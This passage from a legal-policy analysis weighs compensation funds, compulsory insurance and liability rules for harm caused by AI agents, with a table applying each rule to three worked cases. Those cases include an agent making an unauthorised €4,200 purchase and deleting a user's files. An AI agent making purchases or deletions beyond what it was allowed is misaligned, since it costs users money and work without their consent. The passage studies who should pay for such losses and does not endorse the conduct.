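The best rule for volunteers is to hold them liable only if they fail to act after being notified of a flaw, because posting a warning or withdrawing a download takes almost no effort. This rule is too weak for a large project, which should look for flaws before they hurt anyone.

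### A fund or compulsory insurance

A compensation fund pays victims whether or not anyone was careless. Haykel cites the industry-financed American programme for vaccine injuries, which has paid more than $4 billion since the 1980s. In the EU, Article 8(5) of the Product Liability Directive allows member states to use compensation schemes when nobody is liable under the directive or the liable party is insolvent. The European Parliament had wanted to rule out public money for such schemes, but the final text includes only a preference against it.

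Article 8(5) concerns damage from defective products, so a scheme based on it could cover the freelancer's private photos but not the overpriced ticket. It is unclear whether such a scheme could cover free software that the directive excludes. A country could probably create a broader fund under its own law, because the directive does not regulate these losses.

The money could come from a small charge on hosted models, since users of a free agent often pay only the model provider. In the worked example, deletions still cost €240,000 a year after the developer adds the confirmation feature. If a tenth of the 200,000 users ran models on their own machines and paid nothing, the other 180,000 would each pay €1.33 a year, plus administrative costs.

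Nobody has the data to set such a charge accurately. Haykel adds that companies with the safest agents might stay out of a voluntary fund, and that developers might take less care if a fund paid for their mistakes. The US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund reduces this second problem by paying victims first and then seeking repayment from whoever was responsible. An agent fund would also attract false claims. A user who regretted buying a €4,200 ticket could edit his log to show a spending limit of €420, so the fund would need records that users cannot alter. Haykel suggests starting with a pilot for unauthorised transactions above a minimum amount.

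Compulsory insurance has similar advantages if victims can claim directly from the insurer. The duty to insure should fall on integrators and business users, who can shop for a policy, because volunteers often could not buy one.

### The three cases under each rule

The table applies each rule on its own. It assumes that the agent's default settings caused the loss, that neither the user nor the victim was careless, and that everyone liable can pay. It also assumes that the law compensates lost money and work files. A court finds the foundation careless for missing the flaw, but not the volunteer, who had received no report of it. The foundation exceeds the threshold in the control-based rule, but the volunteer does not. The fund deducts €500 from each claim.

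| Rule | Purchase case | Deletion case | Stranger case | Who pays | Who gains a reason to take care |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity, either developer | €0 | €0 | €0 | Victims | Users and the booking company |
| Negligence, volunteer | €0 | €0 | €0 | Victims | Volunteer, up to an amateur's standard |
| Negligence, foundation | €3,780 | €10,500 | €6,000 | Foundation | Foundation |
| Commercial strict liability, free download from either developer | €0 | €0 | €0 | Victims | Users and the booking company |
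| Commercial strict liability, agent bought from an integrator | €3,780 | €10,500 | €6,000 | Integrator | Integrator |
| Strict liability for whoever runs the agent, either developer | €0 | €0 | €6,000 | Victims in the first two cases, user in the third | User |
| Control-based liability, volunteer | €0 | €0 | €0 | Victims | Volunteer, if notice also triggers liability |
| Control-based liability, foundation | €3,780 | €10,500 | €6,000 | Foundation | Foundation |
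| Fund, either developer | €3,280 | €10,000 | €5,500 | Contributors, and victims for the first €500 | Hardly anyone, unless the fund pursues careless parties |

Under the EU directive's limits on damage, these victims would receive no more than €1,500 in total under any rule in the table, so a legislature that wants to help them has to widen those limits too.

When a volunteer did not know about the flaw, the small company can recover its money only from the user or a fund. Making the user pay is fairer to the company, which did not choose to deal with an agent, but a €6,000 bill is harsh on a private person who did nothing wrong. Insurance would reduce the burden if insurers offered private users affordable cover.

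### Combining the rules

A legislature can combine these rules. The most defensible combination would make commercial suppliers and integrators strictly liable, and make everyone who distributes an agent, including volunteers, liable for flaws they have been told about and ignored. When an agent harms a stranger, the user or the user's insurer would pay first and could then recover the money from a liable supplier or developer. The law would have to override the warranty disclaimer to allow that recovery.

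It is harder to decide whether a large non-profit project should also be liable for its default settings before anyone reports a problem. OpenClaw's foundation has the staff to test them, and its choices affect far more people than a hobbyist's. But its donors might leave if their money had to pay for compensation as well as programming. A legislature could begin with liability for commercial suppliers and for known flaws, require integrators and large projects to report serious incidents, and decide about default settings once it knows how often they cause losses.
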